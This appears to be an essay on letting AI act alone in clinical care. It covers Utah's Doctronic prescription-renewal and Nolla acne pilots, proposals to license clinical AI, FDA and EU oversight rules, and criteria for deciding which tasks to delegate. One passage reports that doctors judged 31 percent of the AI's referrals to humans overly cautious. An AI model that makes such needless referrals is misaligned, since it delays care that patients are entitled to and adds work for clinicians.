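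The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out the state's plan to reduce human review in three phases. First, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Next, the AI issues renewals and a clinician reviews them soon afterwards. Finally, clinicians check a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes a second phase in which the company checks only 10 percent of cases, which would be a much bigger reduction in review. In October 2026, doctors were still approving every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

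In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal for 72 percent of requests, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. So out of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewing 720, and the doctor wanted more information before approving about 65 of those. The results also include a higher figure, 97 percent, for the share of recommendations that either the first doctor or a second one found appropriate. But the second doctor reviewed only the renewals the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. A second review of the renewals the first doctor approved might have found some of them inappropriate.

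The AI sent the other 28 percent of requests to a doctor, and the doctors thought 31 percent of these referrals were overly cautious. All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. Doctronic's reviewers also judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered, so they might have missed a symptom it hadn't asked about.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the pilot only after it had started, asked the state in April to suspend it. The board argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash, which the drug may or may not have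 caused. The state refused to suspend the pilot because doctors were still reviewing every case. That was a fair answer in April, but it doesn't address the board's fear about what will happen once doctors stop reviewing every case.

The objection also assumes that clinicians reassess patients carefully at every refill. An AI that asks every patient about rashes may be more thorough than a doctor who approves 40 requests between appointments. The pilot could have tested this by having doctors handle some requests in the usual way and comparing what each method missed.

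Legal responsibility is also unsettled. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) preserves patients' right to sue and lets the state end the pilot at any time. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance for the AI. But according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello finds the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries. She also warns of scope creep, in which a vendor changes a product after it has been accepted, without the scrutiny the original version received.

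The state has meanwhile expanded the experiment. In October 2026 Nolla Health began offering first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. AI chooses the treatment from photographs of the patient's face and a medical history, and each prescription carries a clinician's name although no person writes it. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians will review the first 100 patients' prescriptions beforehand, the next 400 afterwards, and then at least 10 percent each month.

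To move to a phase with less review, Nolla's AI must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time and miss no "hard stops", which are reasons why a patient must not have the drug, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Doctronic's 91 percent would not meet the first condition. Missing no hard stops in 100 patients may be weak evidence that the AI reliably catches them. If ten of those patients have a hard stop, a system that misses one in four would still catch all ten about once in 18 attempts.

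### Licensing AI like a clinician

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, propose a national alternative to such pilots. They would license AI agents that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. In an interview with Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, Alon Bergman described how this would work for an AI providing primary care in a rural clinic that has lost its doctors:

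1. The AI takes all three parts of the US medical licensing examination and any relevant specialty exams. It must score at least as well as the median recent human candidate.
2. It works in the clinic under supervision, as a newly qualified doctor does, while clinicians review a set number of its cases.
3. If it does well enough, it receives a licence for a defined range of tasks in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician.
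4. The licence expires after a year or two. The AI has to renew it, and monitoring continues throughout.

Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight to issue the licences, and developers' fees would pay for it. States would have to accept the office's decision on whether an AI is competent, but could still make their own rules about supervision and scope of practice.

Emanuel and Wachter disagree about whether AI alone will outperform physicians who use it, but both can accept this proposal because it doesn't depend on the answer. In a clinic with no doctors, the choice is between AI and a long wait or drive, and Wachter has argued that AI should be compared with the care people actually get. The supervised stage would also produce evidence on the question they disagree about. Bergman's example is more cautious than Utah's pilots, which aim to let AI issue prescriptions.

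The examination is the weakest part of the proposal. It works for people partly because someone who can pass it can nearly always do other things that nobody tests, such as noticing that a patient is too confused to answer. An AI may pass yet lack those abilities, or still give harmful advice, as the NOHARM results suggest. The supervised stage therefore matters much more, and it will work only if the supervisors catch errors and see enough patients for rare errors to appear.

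Licensing also rests on the assumption that the holder will stay much the same. Doctors change gradually, but a developer can replace a model at once with a new version that makes different mistakes. A fault in a model also affects every clinic that uses it, not just one doctor's patients. The regulator would need to decide which updates require a new test, as the FDA did in advance for UpDoc.

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, called an earlier licensing proposal by Eric Bressman and colleagues a "clever thought experiment". They asked who would be responsible and whether regulators would have the expertise. Bergman partly answers the first question, since he wants the institution that uses the AI to test it on its own patients and report harm. The second question is harder to answer because the regulatory office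 doesn't exist yet.

Bergman wants the AI to hand serious or unfamiliar cases to a human, but the rural clinic has few or no people to take them. Doctronic's AI handed off more than a quarter of requests, even though its task was much simpler. A licence would have to specify who receives such cases and how quickly.

A rival approach would leave licensing to the states. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from an American advocacy group, would create a new type of state-licensed provider for AI services. It argues that without a licence, insurers cannot pay for such care, so only people who can pay for it themselves can use it. States can move faster than Congress, but Bressman told Penn LDI that a patchwork of state rules would serve nobody well. A developer could also start in whichever state requires the least evidence.

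### What the law requires now

Since 2016, US law has exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must use ordinary medical information to make recommendations to a clinician, who must be able to review the basis for them independently so as not to rely mainly on the software. IDx-DR doesn't qualify because it analyses images, and UpDoc doesn't because it instructs patients. A program that suggests diagnoses to a doctor and gives its reasons may qualify.

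In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption. The agency had expected exempt software to offer a clinician several options. It now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The exemption depends on whether a clinician could check the software's reasoning, so a hospital can use exempt software in a way that leaves her no time to check it. The software then makes the decision in practice, as Janhonen and colleagues warned, even though the FDA has not reviewed it.

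Doctronic's system deals directly with patients and is meant eventually to act without a doctor's approval, so it seems to fall outside the exemption. But the FDA said in January that the matter was outside its purview, and by July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah's waivers cover only the state's own enforcement, so the pilots also depend on the FDA continuing not to intervene.

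The European Union's AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs approval from an independent body. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias. Article 14 doesn't require a clinician to approve each result, so an autonomous screening program could comply if someone monitored it properly and could intervene.

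These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start in August 2027, but the EU postponed its high-risk rules in an amendment that took effect in July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The rules will now apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

### Criteria for delegation

Neither set of rules settles which tasks are suitable for AI alone. Four considerations come up repeatedly, and the cases above differ on all of them:

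| Task | Can an error be put right? | Worst likely error | How soon does it show? | Usual alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy screening | Usually, if the next test finds it | Lost sight | A year or more | Often no eye test |
| UpDoc's insulin instructions | Often, if someone treats low blood sugar quickly | Dangerously low blood sugar | Hours | Slower changes of dose |
| Prescription renewal | Depends on the drug | Harm from a drug the patient should have stopped | Days to months | Waiting, perhaps without the drug |
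| Acne creams and gels | Nearly always | Sore skin | Days | A dermatologist at $150 to $300 |

Acne treatment looks the safest to delegate, and Utah was sensible to choose it for first-time prescriptions. But severity alone would be a poor guide, because it also matters whether errors are noticed and corrected in time. Insulin is the most dangerous drug in the table, but it is also the one whose effects patients can measure at home within hours, and an automated pump can correct its own mistake at the next reading. When a program wrongly clears a photograph, the error can in principle be corrected, but that adds little safety if nobody notices it in time.

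Severity also has to be weighed against what happens without AI. Suppose 1,000 people ask to renew a drug. The AI would wrongly renew it for ten and a doctor for five, but 40 would run out while waiting for the doctor. Using the AI alone causes five more wrong renewals and prevents 40 gaps in treatment, so it does less harm overall unless a wrong renewal is more than eight times as bad as a gap. A wrong renewal probably isn't that much worse for a mild blood pressure drug, but it may well be for lithium, which can build up to poisonous levels if a patient's kidneys weaken.

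Regulators should therefore decide drug by drug which renewals AI may handle alone. Utah has started to do this by removing two drugs from Doctronic's list after the criticism. The shortest renewal in the pilot is 30 days, but Utah could also limit what the AI renews alone to a week's supply, which would prevent most gaps in medication while a doctor considers the request.

Measurable outcomes matter because a regulator can use them to decide when to withdraw permission. Utah mainly measures the AI's agreement with doctors, which is a process measure. About three months into the pilot, the state's AI office reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. Doctors may therefore stop approving renewals before anyone knows whether patients are better off.

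Sampling won't reveal rare harms quickly either. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 renewals will include about ten dangerous ones, and a 10 percent sample will contain about one of them. The state could find more by following up patients, for instance by checking whether they went to hospital in the three months after a renewal.

The most persuasive reason to let AI perform a clinical task alone is that the patients would otherwise see nobody. This can justify giving a rural clinic an AI that is worse than a doctor, but it is also the easiest reason to abuse. Rajiva Gupta, a physician, argues in the Hindustan Times that India must avoid AI-only care for people who can't afford a doctor, and wants AI to take over clinical tasks only after tests on Indian patients. His worry about AI-only care is reasonable, because a health service that has installed the AI has less reason to keep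 looking for a doctor. A licence that expires every year or two would at least let the regulator check regularly whether the clinic could now hire one.
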